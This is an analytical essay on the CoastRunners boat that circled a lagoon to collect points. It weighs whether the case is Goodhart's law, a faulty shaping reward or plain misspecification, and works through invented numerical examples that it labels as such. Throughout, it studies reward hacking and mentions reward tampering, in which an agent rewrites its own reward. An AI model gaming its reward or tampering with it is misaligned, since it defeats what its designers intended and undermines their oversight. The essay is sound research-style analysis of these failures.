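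Training the boat looks like selection, because OpenAI could restart the game as often as it liked and lost nothing when an early agent hit a wall. A single race looks like control, because each turn of the boat determines where it is a moment later. Demski observes that researchers developed reinforcement learning with control in mind but often use it to search for good agents, and that game-playing programs are best viewed both ways. Manheim, in *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects*, argues that selection and control form something of a continuum.

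One argument against the causal reading treats training as selection. Garrabrant says that causal Goodhart can't arise when someone chooses among algorithms by their results on test inputs, because choosing an algorithm doesn't change how well it performs. A policy is an algorithm for playing the game, and the loop's average score was the same before training found it as afterwards. On this view, training only selected the loop, so the failure must be extremal or regressional.

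This argument is too broad because it would exclude reward tampering from causal Goodhart. A policy that rewrites its own reward function also has a high measured reward before training finds it, so training could select it in the same way. Krakovna and Kumar, who link extremal Goodhart with selection and causal Goodhart with control, would then lose their main example of the causal type.

Krakovna and Kumar can keep it by looking at what the agent does during an episode, where rewriting the reward is plainly an intervention. But steering into the lagoon during an episode is an intervention too. They can still distinguish the two failures, because one arises from the choice of reward and the other from its implementation. That distinction concerns where the designers went wrong, and it doesn't make one failure causal and the other not.

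The boat loop can be both extremal and causal Goodhart, at different levels. It is extremal because, among all the policies training could reach, the highest-scoring ones lay outside the group for which OpenAI expected score to reflect racing. It is also causal, because within a race the agent got those scores by increasing a cause of points that OpenAI had ignored, which explains why the scores were so high.

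The causal label, though, fits too many cases. Synthesis AI's *AI Safety II*, a company blog post on Goodhart's law, describes an experiment in which researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot knocked the red block over instead. Stacking raises the bottom face and achieves the goal, while knocking the block over only raises the bottom face, so the boat's diagram fits this case too. It probably fits most exploits of a reward. Calling an exploit "causal" may then add little beyond the fact that the agent got the reward without doing the task, unless one also names the ignored cause.

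### The cobra effect

Synthesis AI discusses the boat under *adversarial* Goodhart. It argues that Goodhart failures in reinforcement learning almost inevitably become adversarial, because an agent that actively maximizes a proxy will exploit any gap between the proxy and the designers' intentions as soon as doing so increases the proxy.

The relevant subtype is the *cobra effect*. In the well-known story, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Synthesis AI doubts much of that story and prefers a better-documented one from Hanoi in 1902. The French paid a bounty for rats' tails there, and living rats without tails soon appeared around the city. Cutting off a tail earned the bounty but left the rat free to breed, much as hitting targets in the lagoon earned the boat points without finishing the race.

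Manheim and Garrabrant write the effect of an incentive as

agent's new goal = agent's old goal + regulator's metric.

In the normal cobra effect, the agent responds to an incentive by raising the metric through an ignored cause, which is how the boat got its points. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* also describes a non-causal cobra effect, in which the agent's selection pressure produces extremal or regressional Goodhart. So calling the boat loop a cobra effect doesn't decide between the causal and extremal readings. It adds the claim that one party set the incentive and another responded to it.

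That claim is doubtful. The rat catchers of Hanoi wanted money whether or not the French offered a bounty. As far as anyone has reported, the boat agent had no old goal, so the first term on the right of the formula is zero and only the score remains. In Garrabrant's account, an adversary has its own goal and arranges for high values of the proxy to coincide with it. An agent that pursues only the proxy has no such separate goal. Gao and colleagues reserve the adversarial type for policies that actively manipulate the proxy, and they thought the language models in their 2022 experiments were not powerful enough to do so. The 2016 boat agent was probably no more capable of it.

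It isn't clear that the agent had the score as a goal. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, describes a view in which reward shapes a system's habits in particular situations but doesn't necessarily become its goal. The boat may simply have learned to turn when the lagoon looked a certain way, because similar turns had earned points before.

In that case, only the training process searched for a higher score, and OpenAI ran it. Manheim and Garrabrant treat a teacher changing grades as causal Goodhart if the teacher is the regulator, but as a different case if the teacher is an agent responding to someone else's rules. The boat's case is more like the first, because OpenAI both chose the score and ran the training, so it had no second party to conflict with.

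## The case for plain reward misspecification

OpenAI presented the boat as an example of what happens when designers "misspecify" a reward function, and traced the loop to the layout of the targets. Its explanation doesn't mention Goodhart's law. A reward function is *misspecified* if, as written, it ranks some unwanted behaviour above the wanted one. On this account, circling earned a higher score than racing, and training found the higher-scoring behaviour. This explanation doesn't depend on whether score and racing had ever been correlated.

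One passage in the post comes close to Goodhart's law. OpenAI wrote that designers frequently settle for "imperfect but easily measured proxies" because it is often hard or impossible to capture exactly what an agent should do, and that these proxies often work well but sometimes don't. But a proxy can be imperfect from the start, before anything is optimized against it. The post refers readers to a longer treatment in a paper that Amodei and others had published six months earlier. That paper discusses Goodhart's law as one of several causes of such failures.

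### Six sources of reward hacking

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) distinguishes accidents in which the designer specifies the wrong objective from those in which the objective is sound but the system learns it badly. Maximizing a wrong objective does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". If OpenAI is right that looping can score higher than finishing the course normally, the boat belongs in the first category. More training might have fixed the behavior if the agent had circled only because it never discovered the rest of the track.

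Amodei and colleagues include objectives open to *reward hacking* among the wrong objectives. In reward hacking, some easy solution maximizes the objective as written but defeats its purpose. They list six sources of reward hacking, and Goodhart's law is the fourth. The other five are goals that the agent can observe only in part, systems so complicated that they contain unnoticed exploits, rewards that depend on abstract concepts, feedback loops, and tampering with whatever physically computes the reward. The sources overlap, since the paper calls feedback loops a special case of Goodhart's law, but Amodei and colleagues clearly regard Goodhart's law as narrower than reward hacking.

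"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates Goodhart's law with an office-cleaning robot. Its designer notices that under ordinary circumstances the robot cleans more when it uses more bleach, and so rewards it for using bleach. The robot then pours bleach down the drain. The designer saw a real pattern before relying on it, whereas OpenAI did not report observing one before rewarding the boat for its score. The paper's definition is slightly looser than its example. It requires an objective that is "seemingly highly correlated" with the task, and OpenAI's assumption about the score might meet that condition. But it also requires the correlation to break down under strong optimization, which can't happen if the correlation only seemed to exist.

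The boat's behavior resembles a case that Amodei and colleagues mention before their list of six sources and don't assign to any of them. A robot that gets a reward for each mess it cleans up may make new messes in order to clean them. The reward counts acts of cleaning and ignores how clean the office is, much as the CoastRunners score counts hits and ignores progress. This case is a better match than feedback loops, which the paper illustrates with a system that shows popular advertisements in larger type, making them more popular still. The boat's rewards don't build on themselves in this way, because the tenth circuit of the lagoon earns the same as the first.

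Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers, also explain the boat without Goodhart's law. They call its behavior *specification gaming*, which means achieving the stated objective in a way that has nothing to do with what the operator wanted. They also describe a captive dolphin in Mississippi whose handler gave it fish for bringing in trash. The dolphin kept a store of trash in a corner and tore off small pieces, each of which earned a fish. We can explain what went wrong by the fact that the handler rewarded each piece, without knowing how the number of pieces and the cleanliness of the pool had varied together in the past.

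### Counting targets

The same kind of explanation works for the boat. The loop outscores the course once an episode is long enough, and counting targets gives the threshold. If the course has *N* targets that each count once, for one point, and the agent hits three targets in the lagoon every *t* seconds, the loop scores higher in an episode of *T* seconds when

*T* > *Nt*/3.

The values here are invented because OpenAI published none of the real ones. If the course has 40 targets and each circuit of the loop takes 6 seconds, the loop outscores a perfect run of the course in any episode longer than 80 seconds. In a 100-second episode, the loop earns 50 points and a perfect run earns 40.

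A Goodhart effect needs a statistical relationship that can break down, but this calculation uses no data from human players and no averages or correlations. Even if nobody had ever played CoastRunners, and there had been no data on how score related to racing, the loop would still have scored more than finishing the course.

Circling first and racing at the end may still earn more than looping throughout. If a fast boat can complete the course in 60 seconds, that plan earns 60 points in a 100-second episode, and a perfect learner would finish the race 40 seconds later than necessary. If the course takes 90 seconds, the agent does best to stay in the lagoon for the whole episode. The reward is misspecified in both cases because it gives a higher score to a late finish or no finish than to a prompt one.

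One phrase in the 2016 post is therefore a little misleading. OpenAI wrote that the faulty reward led the agent to put reward signals "above other measures of success", but the agent was trained on the score alone and had no other measure.

### The bicycle

Researchers had met the same problem with a bicycle almost two decades earlier. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. They used *reward shaping*, which means adding rewards for intermediate steps to make a task easier to learn. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles.

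Klassen (2016) quotes their description in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The circles had a radius of 20 to 50 metres and ran "around the starting point". Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, say instead that the bicycle circled the goal, which contradicts the original wording. If the goal is far away, half of a circle with a 20-metre radius brings the bicycle about 40 metres closer to it, and the other half takes the bicycle back. The reward function rewarded the first half and did not penalise the second.

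Klassen reduces the problem to a row of positions with the goal at one end. Each ordinary move costs 1 point, and reaching the goal pays 100. To encourage the bicycle, the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward and a move back then earn

(−1 + 3) + (−1) = 1 point,

and if the ride has no time limit, the bicycle can rock to and fro until it has earned more than the goal pays. Deducting 3 points for every move away repairs this. The same two moves then earn (−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2, exactly what they earned before the designer added anything.

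### Rewards that cancel round a circle

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives every state *s* of the game a number Φ(*s*), called its *potential*, and for each move from *s* to a new state *s*′ adds the reward

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Here γ is the discount factor, the weight that each later step gets relative to the one before it. If γ is 1, later rewards count in full, and a journey from *s*₀ through *s*₁ and onward to *s*ₙ earns

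[Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + [Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … + [Φ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*ₙ₋₁)] = Φ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀).

Everything in between cancels, so a journey that ends where it began earns nothing, whatever route it takes. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare such rewards to conservative fields in physics, such as gravity. A walker who climbs a hill and returns to the same spot has gained no height.

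Ng and colleagues proved that adding rewards of this form never changes which policies are best. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the highest total reward an agent can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. The added rewards change this to *Q*(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*), because the later potentials cancel. Since Φ(*s*) is the same for every action in *s*, the action that was best before is still best. As Klassen notes, the same subtraction applies to the value of any policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

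Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other added reward may make an inferior policy the best one unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to rewards that lacked the required form.

The CoastRunners score is not potential-based either. After a circuit of the lagoon, the boat is back where it started and the three targets have reappeared, but the score has gone up. A potential-based reward would have summed to zero over the circuit.

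CoastRunners' scoring fails the test even if the state includes the clock and the score, so that the game is never in quite the same state twice. Φ could then be the number of points so far, which would make every point a difference in potential. But when γ is 1, the theorem requires the potential to be zero once the episode is over, so a reward built this way would have to subtract all the points at the end. Every complete episode from the same starting position would then earn the same total. In CoastRunners, racers and the looping agent kept their points and ended with different totals.

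In a precise sense, then, the score was a faulty shaping reward, which is roughly how DeepMind later described it. But that description is incomplete, because Ng and colleagues were concerned with rewards that a designer adds to a reward that already expresses the goal, and OpenAI reported no separate reward for winning. If OpenAI had replaced the target points with potential-based ones and added nothing else, every run would have received the same total reward and the agent would have had no reason to race. The score therefore had two faults, since it rewarded going round in circles and, as far as anyone knows, did not reward finishing first.

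An experiment from the 1999 paper, which Klassen also describes, shows a safer way to use targets. An agent on a grid had to pick up four numbered flags in order and then go to a goal. The potential rose each time the agent picked up the next flag, so the flags guided it along its route much as OpenAI seems to have expected the targets to guide the boat. The game's state recorded which flags the agent had collected, so each flag counted only once. If the game had put a flag back, the agent would have lost the reward it had earned for it, whereas CoastRunners put its targets back without deducting anything.

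### Means treated as ends

Rewarding a boat for circling is an obvious fault once someone has pointed it out. Marklund and colleagues constructed an example with three states to show that even small errors in a reward can do as much harm as possible. In the *common state*, the agent earns nothing and usually fails when it tries to leave. If it succeeds, it reaches the *instrumental goal*, where it loses 1 point per step. It can stay there indefinitely or move on to the *terminal goal*, which gives a large reward *M* and sends it back to the common state. The human wants the highest average reward per step.

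If *M* = 20 and each attempt to leave the common state has a 1 in 50 chance of success, an agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 50 steps in the common state and one step in each of the others. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 points every 52 steps, or about 0.37 per step.

Suppose the designer, knowing that the agent has to pass through the instrumental goal, rewards it with 1 point there instead of deducting 1. An agent that keeps moving then earns 21 proxy points every 52 steps, about 0.40 per step, while an agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns 1 per step. An agent that maximizes the proxy therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest any policy can get.

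| Policy | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keep moving to the terminal goal | about 0.40 | about 0.37 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | 1 | −1 |

A smaller proxy reward would have the same effect. If the designer awards *x* points at the instrumental goal, staying is better whenever *x* is greater than (20 + *x*)/52, or above about 0.39. That is less than 2 percent of the reward for the terminal goal. If the chance of leaving the common state falls to 1 in 1,000, the threshold falls to about 0.02.

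According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is this sensitive when the agent can't often reach the truly rewarding states but can easily revisit states that are valuable only because they lead to something else. CoastRunners appears to fit, since a boat can finish a race only once but can hit the targets in the lagoon again and again. They list the boat race as a well-known case in which a reward for intermediate steps had unintended consequences. On this view, OpenAI made a mistake that was already known. Marklund and colleagues quote Sutton and Barto's 1998 textbook on reinforcement learning, which warned that an agent rewarded for subgoals might find a way to achieve them without achieving the real goal.

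The boat doesn't fit their formal definition so well. They say that a proxy *conflates* means and ends when, apart from a change of scale and a constant, it equals

(1 − β)*r* + β*V*,

where *r* is the true reward of a state, *V* is its value in terms of the rewards that can follow from it, and β is greater than 0. Riding towards the goal does have value in this sense, because it gets the bicycle closer. A target on the racecourse is at best a sign of how far the boat has come, and a boat that narrowly missed it would be just as near the finish. A target in the lagoon, on its tenth appearance, isn't even that. Marklund and colleagues concede that their definition is probably too strict for real settings, and their theorem covers only the three-state example. The comparison with the boat depends on the two features of the environment, and CoastRunners could have had those features even if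 nobody had ever thought of the lagoon targets as a means of winning.

### Does misspecification exclude Goodhart's law?

A defender of the Goodhart reading can accept all of this. The score and the layout of the targets presumably stayed the same throughout training, so the misspecification was there from the start. But the agent's behaviour changed, and the flaw in the score would have made little difference while the agent was still steering more or less at random. Goodhart's law would then explain how the flaw that misspecification describes came to matter.

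The inequality for the loop gives this reply some support, because the time *t* for a circuit depends partly on the agent's skill. On the invented course of 40 targets, with an episode of 100 seconds, an agent that takes 8 seconds per circuit to hit the three targets earns about 37 points in the lagoon, fewer than it would get from a perfect race. If it cuts the circuit to 7 seconds, it earns about 43. That one-second improvement reverses which behaviour scores higher, although the scoring rule hasn't changed.

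Some theoretical work makes a similar point about much more capable systems. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study agents that pursue a fixed, imperfect objective defined over outcomes. Under the conditions of their proofs, random or simple behaviour is safe, but a sufficiently capable agent brings about a catastrophe. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and even produces valuable results, with the same flawed objective. The theorems concern complex environments, not small video games, so they don't establish whether a half-trained boat would have raced well, but they do show that an objective can be flawed without causing harm.

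Experiments also provide evidence of this. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) cites Pan and colleagues, who built proxy rewards by hand for several environments and trained agents on them. Optimizing the proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In each of the other four, either the proxy ranked the wanted behaviour highest or the agents failed to find whatever ranked above it, and the count alone doesn't show which. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* also illustrates reward hacking with a curve on which the true reward rises and then falls while the proxy keeps rising. Karwowski and colleagues likewise use Goodhart's law to explain reward gaming, and regard the two as closely related.

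These arguments establish that optimization matters, but Goodhart's law also requires the proxy to have correlated with the goal in some range of ordinary cases. Almost any bad reward does more damage when the agent is better at collecting it. Suppose OpenAI had rewarded the boat for hitting the walls. An untrained boat might have drifted a little way along the track, while a trained one would have rammed the walls constantly. Better training would have produced worse racing, but it would be odd to call this a case of Goodhart's law, since nobody could have thought that hitting walls was a sign of good racing.

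Misspecification is therefore the safer diagnosis, because it requires only OpenAI's report that the loop outscored every normal completion of the course. A Goodhart effect also requires an earlier relationship between score and racing.

Plain misspecification is also a less informative diagnosis. The bleach, the dolphin, the bicycle and the boat all involve misspecified rewards, and so would a boat trained to hit walls. Amodei and colleagues warn against treating such cases as separate mistakes by designers who should simply have chosen better objectives. They think it more useful to look for the general causes that make good objectives hard to choose. The circular route that keeps earning points is one such cause, and a designer can look for it before training starts. But it doesn't explain why experienced researchers thought the score would be a good enough objective. Goodhart's law would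 explain that if, in the races they had in mind, players with more points really were better racers. If those players were no better at racing, the score was a poor measure from the beginning, and misspecification is a complete diagnosis.

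## Whether score ever tracked winning

If Goodhart's law explains the boat's loop, optimization must have broken an earlier relationship between score and racing. OpenAI assumed there was such a relationship, but that assumption doesn't show that the relationship existed or that anyone had measured it.

### What OpenAI assumed

OpenAI expected the score to "reflect" the goal of finishing, which suggests that one could judge a race by its score. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), written for a textbook on value alignment, gives the assumption as maximizing the score would indirectly encourage the agent to finish. The boat disproved only this second claim. The first could still be true of every race that people have played, and a Goodhart reading needs it to have been true.

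The assumption that score tracked winning may have come from habit more than from data. Dharna and colleagues note that researchers who trained agents on the Arcade Learning Environment, a standard collection of Atari games, used the in-game score as the reward by convention. That works well enough for games people play for points, but people play a racing game to win.

No published source reports a measurement of whether score tracked winning. OpenAI put CoastRunners in a benchmark for racing games, so it meant the score to measure racing ability. It also had human scores, since it reported how the agent compared with them. Recording where those players finished would have been enough for a rough check.

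Score could still have tracked winning even if nobody measured it. Dharna and colleagues say a human player understands that the targets are not the main objective. Someone who is trying to win hits targets along the way, so a player who gets further should have more points.

That argument is about distance, but OpenAI wanted speed and a good finishing position. If everyone completes the course, everyone has passed the same targets, so their scores differ only by the targets they missed. A slower player might even score higher. One who swerves to hit every target could collect 1,000 points and come fourth, while one who takes the shortest line misses ten 10-point targets and wins with 900. So a strong correlation between score and finishing position is plausible in human races, but it depends on when a race ends and how much time players lose by chasing targets.

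### Ten invented races

The relationship is strongest if a race stops before everyone has finished. Suppose it ends when the first boat crosses the line, and let *progress* be the percentage of the course the player has covered by then, so 100 means a win. Each percent brings about 10 points, with some variation because the targets are unevenly spaced and players miss some. The invented results below are for ten people who race without looping, followed by the looping agent in the last row.

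| Race | Progress (%) | Points from progress | Points from circling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 690 | 0 | 690 |
| 2 | 75 | 760 | 0 | 760 |
| 3 | 80 | 790 | 0 | 790 |
| 4 | 85 | 850 | 0 | 850 |
| 5 | 88 | 890 | 0 | 890 |
| 6 | 90 | 890 | 0 | 890 |
| 7 | 93 | 940 | 0 | 940 |
| 8 | 96 | 950 | 0 | 950 |
| 9 | 98 | 990 | 0 | 990 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Loop | 10 | 100 | 950 | 1,050 |

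The numbers match OpenAI's report. The loop scores 20 percent more than the human average of 875, or about 1,050, and no normal race earns more than 1,000.

Across the ten human races, the correlation between score and progress is 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Adding the single loop lowers it to −0.11, and adding ten identical loops instead lowers it to −0.67.

Adding the loops sharply lowers the pooled correlation, but among the ten human races it is still 0.996. The inference from a high score to a good race failed for the loops, which the human sample didn't contain. The pooled correlation depends on how many loops one adds, and the same sensitivity to the sample made the sampling test for causal Goodhart less clear.

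The last row could also be a human player. If one player in eleven had circled in the lagoon, the effect on the correlation would have been the same, so score could have correlated with winning among OpenAI's human players only if almost none of them circled. Their high average score doesn't show that almost none did, because circling would have raised it.

Even a correlation of 0.996 would not have made the score safe to train on, because driving along the course causes both points and progress, and the agent could earn points without doing it. Majka and colleagues distinguish three causal structures in studying how a proxy diverges from a goal, and they treat a hidden common cause, or *confounding factor*, as the classic one. A Goodhart reading therefore requires a real correlation but not a causal one.

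### Definitions that ignore the past

Several papers have tried to define this kind of failure formally, and some of their definitions don't ask whether the proxy was ever any good. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* is the clearest example. It calls two reward functions *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, that is, if there are policies π and π′ with

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′),

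where *J* is a policy's expected total reward. For the boat, let *J*₁ be the score, *J*₂ the quality of the racing, π the course and π′ the loop. OpenAI's ceiling comparison supplies the first inequality, and nobody disputes the second. The score is therefore hackable, and the paper mentions the boat in its opening lines as an example of reward hacking. The verdict needs no human races, and the definition assumes nothing about the path that training takes from one policy to another.

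Calling the boat's reward "hackable" is correct but tells us very little about it, because almost every reward is hackable in this sense. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. Rewarding it for both the attic and the bedroom causes no such reversal, but only because the robot chooses from a short list of fixed plans. Once policies may include any degree of randomness, the paper proves that every pair of reward functions is hackable unless they rank all policies alike or one of them is constant. A reward for hitting walls would therefore be hackable too. The definition also works in both directions, so racing well would count as a hackable proxy for scoring points.

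Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, distinguish finer degrees of the effect. They write the proxy as *M* = *G* + ξ, where *G* is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them, and look only at cases in which *M* exceeds a threshold *m*, which they then raise. If proxy and goal stay correlated and the goal approaches its maximum, there is no Goodhart effect. If the correlation fades but the goal still approaches its maximum, the effect is *benign*. It is *weak* if the expected goal stays below some level short of the maximum, and *strong* if the goal falls to its minimum.

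In the benign grade, the correlation weakens while the goal keeps improving, so a falling correlation alone does not show harm. Suppose *G* and ξ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variances of 2 and 1. For large *m*, the expected goal is then about 2*m*/3, and the correlation among the selected cases is about 2.45/*m*. Raising *m* from 10 to 20 doubles the expected goal from about 6.7 to 13.3 and halves the correlation from about 0.24 to 0.12.

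In their example of the strong grade, large discrepancies tend to occur where the goal is small. With one choice of their parameters, the expected goal among cases above *m* shrinks like 1/*m*², so at *m* = 10 it is about a hundredth, compared with an average of 1 over all cases. The lagoon resembles this because collecting extra points takes time away from racing. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had already found that proxy and goal can correlate negatively among the top values of the proxy when extreme discrepancies are common enough. The two highest scores in the invented table follow this pattern, with 1,050 points for 10 percent progress and 1,000 for a win.

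Majka and El-Mhamdi cite OpenAI's post among the notable cases of reward hacking but don't classify the boat loop as strong or weak Goodhart. It would be strong if the highest-scoring plan is to circle until the episode ends, and weak if that plan is to circle for a while and then finish late. The rules needed to determine which plan scores higher are missing. The classification also depends only on the top end of the proxy. A proxy that was the exact opposite of the goal would count as strong Goodhart too, so classifying the boat loop as strong wouldn't show that the score had ever tracked winning.

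### A proxy has to have been good once

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object to definitions of this kind. They would not call it reward hacking if a designer trained an agent on the negative of the true reward and the true reward fell, because that measure was never a reasonable proxy. They argue that people who write a reward by hand usually imagine a distribution of behaviour and choose a reward that captures their objective within it.

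They call a reward a *correlated proxy* if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under some *base policy*. Reward hacking, as they define it, occurs when a policy optimized for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

They tested this in five simulated settings where, unlike OpenAI, they could measure both the true reward and the proxy. In one, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. The true reward is the negative of everyone's total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate under the base policy, a model of ordinary human driving. Cars trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast but left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to about −57,380. In all five settings, the proxy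 and true reward correlated under the base policy, and the true reward dropped after training.

The boat seems to closely resemble the on-ramp case. People trying to win are the natural base policy, since OpenAI seems to have had them in mind. The loop surely did worse at racing than they did, so the case meets the second part of the definition. It is unknown whether it meets the first part, which is stricter than it seems because Laidlaw and colleagues measure the correlation moment by moment rather than race by race.

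In a hypothetical race of 100 moments, a human player's boat moves forward in 80, is stuck in the other 20, and hits a target in 20 of the moving moments. If the true reward is 1 for every moment of forward movement and 0 otherwise, its correlation with target hits is 0.25 (ignoring any discount on later moments), so the score qualifies as a proxy. If the true reward is 1 for crossing the finish line and 0 otherwise, and there is no target on the line, the correlation is about −0.05, so the score doesn't qualify. OpenAI described the goal as finishing, which is closer to the second version. Scores could therefore track winning almost perfectly over whole races, as in the invented table, and still not qualify as a proxy. It seems more sensible to apply the idea to whole races here, though that departs from the definition as written.

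### The rise and the fall

Karwowski and colleagues consider whether the proxy tracked true performance earlier in training, rather than under a base policy. They treat reward gaming as any unintended way of increasing reward, and *Goodharting* as the special case in which optimizing the proxy improves true performance at first but makes it worse past some threshold.

Gao and colleagues measured a curve of this shape in language models. They let *d* stand for the distance between the optimized model and the original one (the square root of a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ). When they chose the best of many sampled answers, the true score followed

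*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the true score peaks at 2.5 when *d* is 5, and it is back to zero when *d* is 10. They settled on this formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers and then checked it on samples of up to 60,000, so it was a real prediction. For reinforcement learning they fitted a slightly different curve, which also rises and falls.

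The artificial worlds in which Karwowski and colleagues looked for the same shape were square grids of up to 14 by 14 cells, grids with a cliff edge that the agent could slip over, worlds with random transitions among up to 512 states, and branching trees. In each world they drew two reward functions at random, took one as the true reward *R*₀, and made ten proxies by blending in more and more of the other:

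*R*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*R*₀ + *tR*₁, with *t* between 0 and 1.

The experiments varied the strength of optimization by changing how much randomness remained in the agent's choices, from nearly random behaviour to nearly the best policy for the proxy. True performance ended below its earlier peak in 19.3 percent of cases.

Most of these imperfect proxies did not produce a fall in the true reward, so the boat's faulty reward is not by itself good evidence of Goodharting. The experiment also can't show whether the boat's score ever tracked winning. Its proxies were blended with the true reward, so nearly all of them start out positively related to it, and their geometry then makes an early improvement almost certain. It is doubtful whether the boat's score had that positive relationship to winning.

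Whether racing performance rose and then fell during training also depends on how one measures it. An untrained agent pressing keys at random would hardly ever finish, and the looping boat didn't finish either. If the measure is finishing, a rise and fall requires that the half-trained agent sometimes completed the course. If the measure is distance covered, the agent need only have learned to drive forward for a while before it settled in the lagoon. That is easy to believe, since it had to reach the lagoon somehow, but a short trip there is not much success at racing.

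### How broad is "Goodhart"?

People also disagree about what counts as Goodhart's law. A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that regressional Goodhart isn't Goodhart. In Garrabrant's basketball example, seven-footers are still better players on average than people who are 6′3″. Height was an imperfect measure of ability before anyone selected on it, and it is no worse at the top of the range.

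The post sets out four possible meanings of Goodhart's law. Two are Goodhart's own wording and the popular version. A third, broader meaning is that attempts to optimize a goal through an imperfect but correlated proxy will often fail. The fourth and preferred meaning covers only failures beyond the error that an imperfect correlation makes inevitable. Manheim replied that his paper with Garrabrant more clearly connected the regressional type to the tendency of correlated quantities to diverge at their extremes.

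The objection has some force, but it matters more for the boat that all four meanings, even the broadest, involve a *correlated* proxy. The correlation between score and winning is missing here, so choosing a broader definition from this list doesn't make the boat a Goodhart case.

The boat loop is a case of Goodhart's law in a looser sense of the term. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* notes that people often use the name for the general observation that optimizing proxies tends to produce perverse results. But in that sense, the label adds nothing to the statement that OpenAI trained the boat on a bad reward, and the four types have nothing to explain, because they are supposed to explain how the relationship between a proxy and a goal broke down.

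### Records that would settle it

Two sets of records would settle most of this question: the score and finishing position of each human race, and a plot of the agent's progress along the course beside its score, from the start of training until the loop appeared. The two could easily disagree, because score and finishing position might have been strongly correlated for human players even if the agent went straight to the lagoon. The verdicts below assume that human races are the base policy and that the correlation is measured over whole races.

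| Human races | Agent's racing during training | Laidlaw and colleagues | Karwowski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher scores went with better finishes | Improved, then got worse | Reward hacking | Goodharting |
| Higher scores went with better finishes | Never improved | Reward hacking | Not Goodharting |
| No such link | Improved, then got worse | Not reward hacking | Goodharting |
| No such link | Never improved | Not reward hacking | Not Goodharting |

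The score is hackable in all four rows. In the last, misspecification would be the whole story.

The set of human records wouldn't have to be large, since a correlation above about 0.63 across ten races, or about 0.36 across thirty, would be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The records would need to include the players' instructions, because people asked for the highest possible score might have found the lagoon themselves, while people asked to win would show whether score normally goes with racing well. OpenAI did not say which instruction its players received.

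## How retellings and a replica changed the case

Most people who cite the boat describe it in a sentence or a paragraph, and many change the story a little. Some changes are harmless, but others alter facts that the classification depends on, so a reader who knows only one retelling may reach a different answer from someone who has read the 2016 post.

### Who gave the boat its points

The shaping reading comes mainly from DeepMind's version. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Specification gaming* that the agent "was given a shaping reward" for hitting green blocks along the track, and that this changed the optimal policy to going in circles. A change implies that the optimal policy was different before, so the wording suggests that the agent already had a reward for finishing and that someone added points for the blocks to help it learn.

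OpenAI reported no separate reward for finishing. Removing the target points would still leave a reward for finishing in DeepMind's version, but as far as anyone knows, it would leave no reward at all in OpenAI's.

DeepMind's sentence has a more charitable reading. The makers of CoastRunners probably put targets along the route to draw players along it, and points that do this are a kind of shaping, whoever designed them. The points give human players an extra incentive on top of wanting to win, but they were the agent's only reward.

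Dharna and colleagues make a similar change with a single word by saying that the game gives "additional" points for hitting pylons. After one paragraph on Goodhart's law and another on shaping rewards, they also introduce the boat as a straightforward example of "this phenomenon". They probably mean both, since they say shaping rewards are particularly vulnerable to the problem the law describes.

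Their main illustration of Goodhart's law is NetHack, a dungeon game where the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom and return to the surface. Success is so rare that an agent rewarded only for succeeding would learn nothing, so researchers commonly train agents on the game's score. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly. NetHack's score does reward going deeper into the dungeon, so there is some reason to think it once correlated with progress. OpenAI's description of CoastRunners gives less reason to think that game's score did, which makes the boat a less straightforward example than NetHack.

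Victoria Krakovna co-wrote both of these retellings, as well as *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, which calls the boat extremal. The different explanations don't establish that she kept changing her mind. One of the two people behind the 2019 mapping later commented that they still endorsed it, and a shaping reward can be the designers' mistake while a change in regime is how the proxy then fails. However, the accounts differ on the facts, since the shaping account implies a separate reward for finishing and the 2019 account requires only the score.

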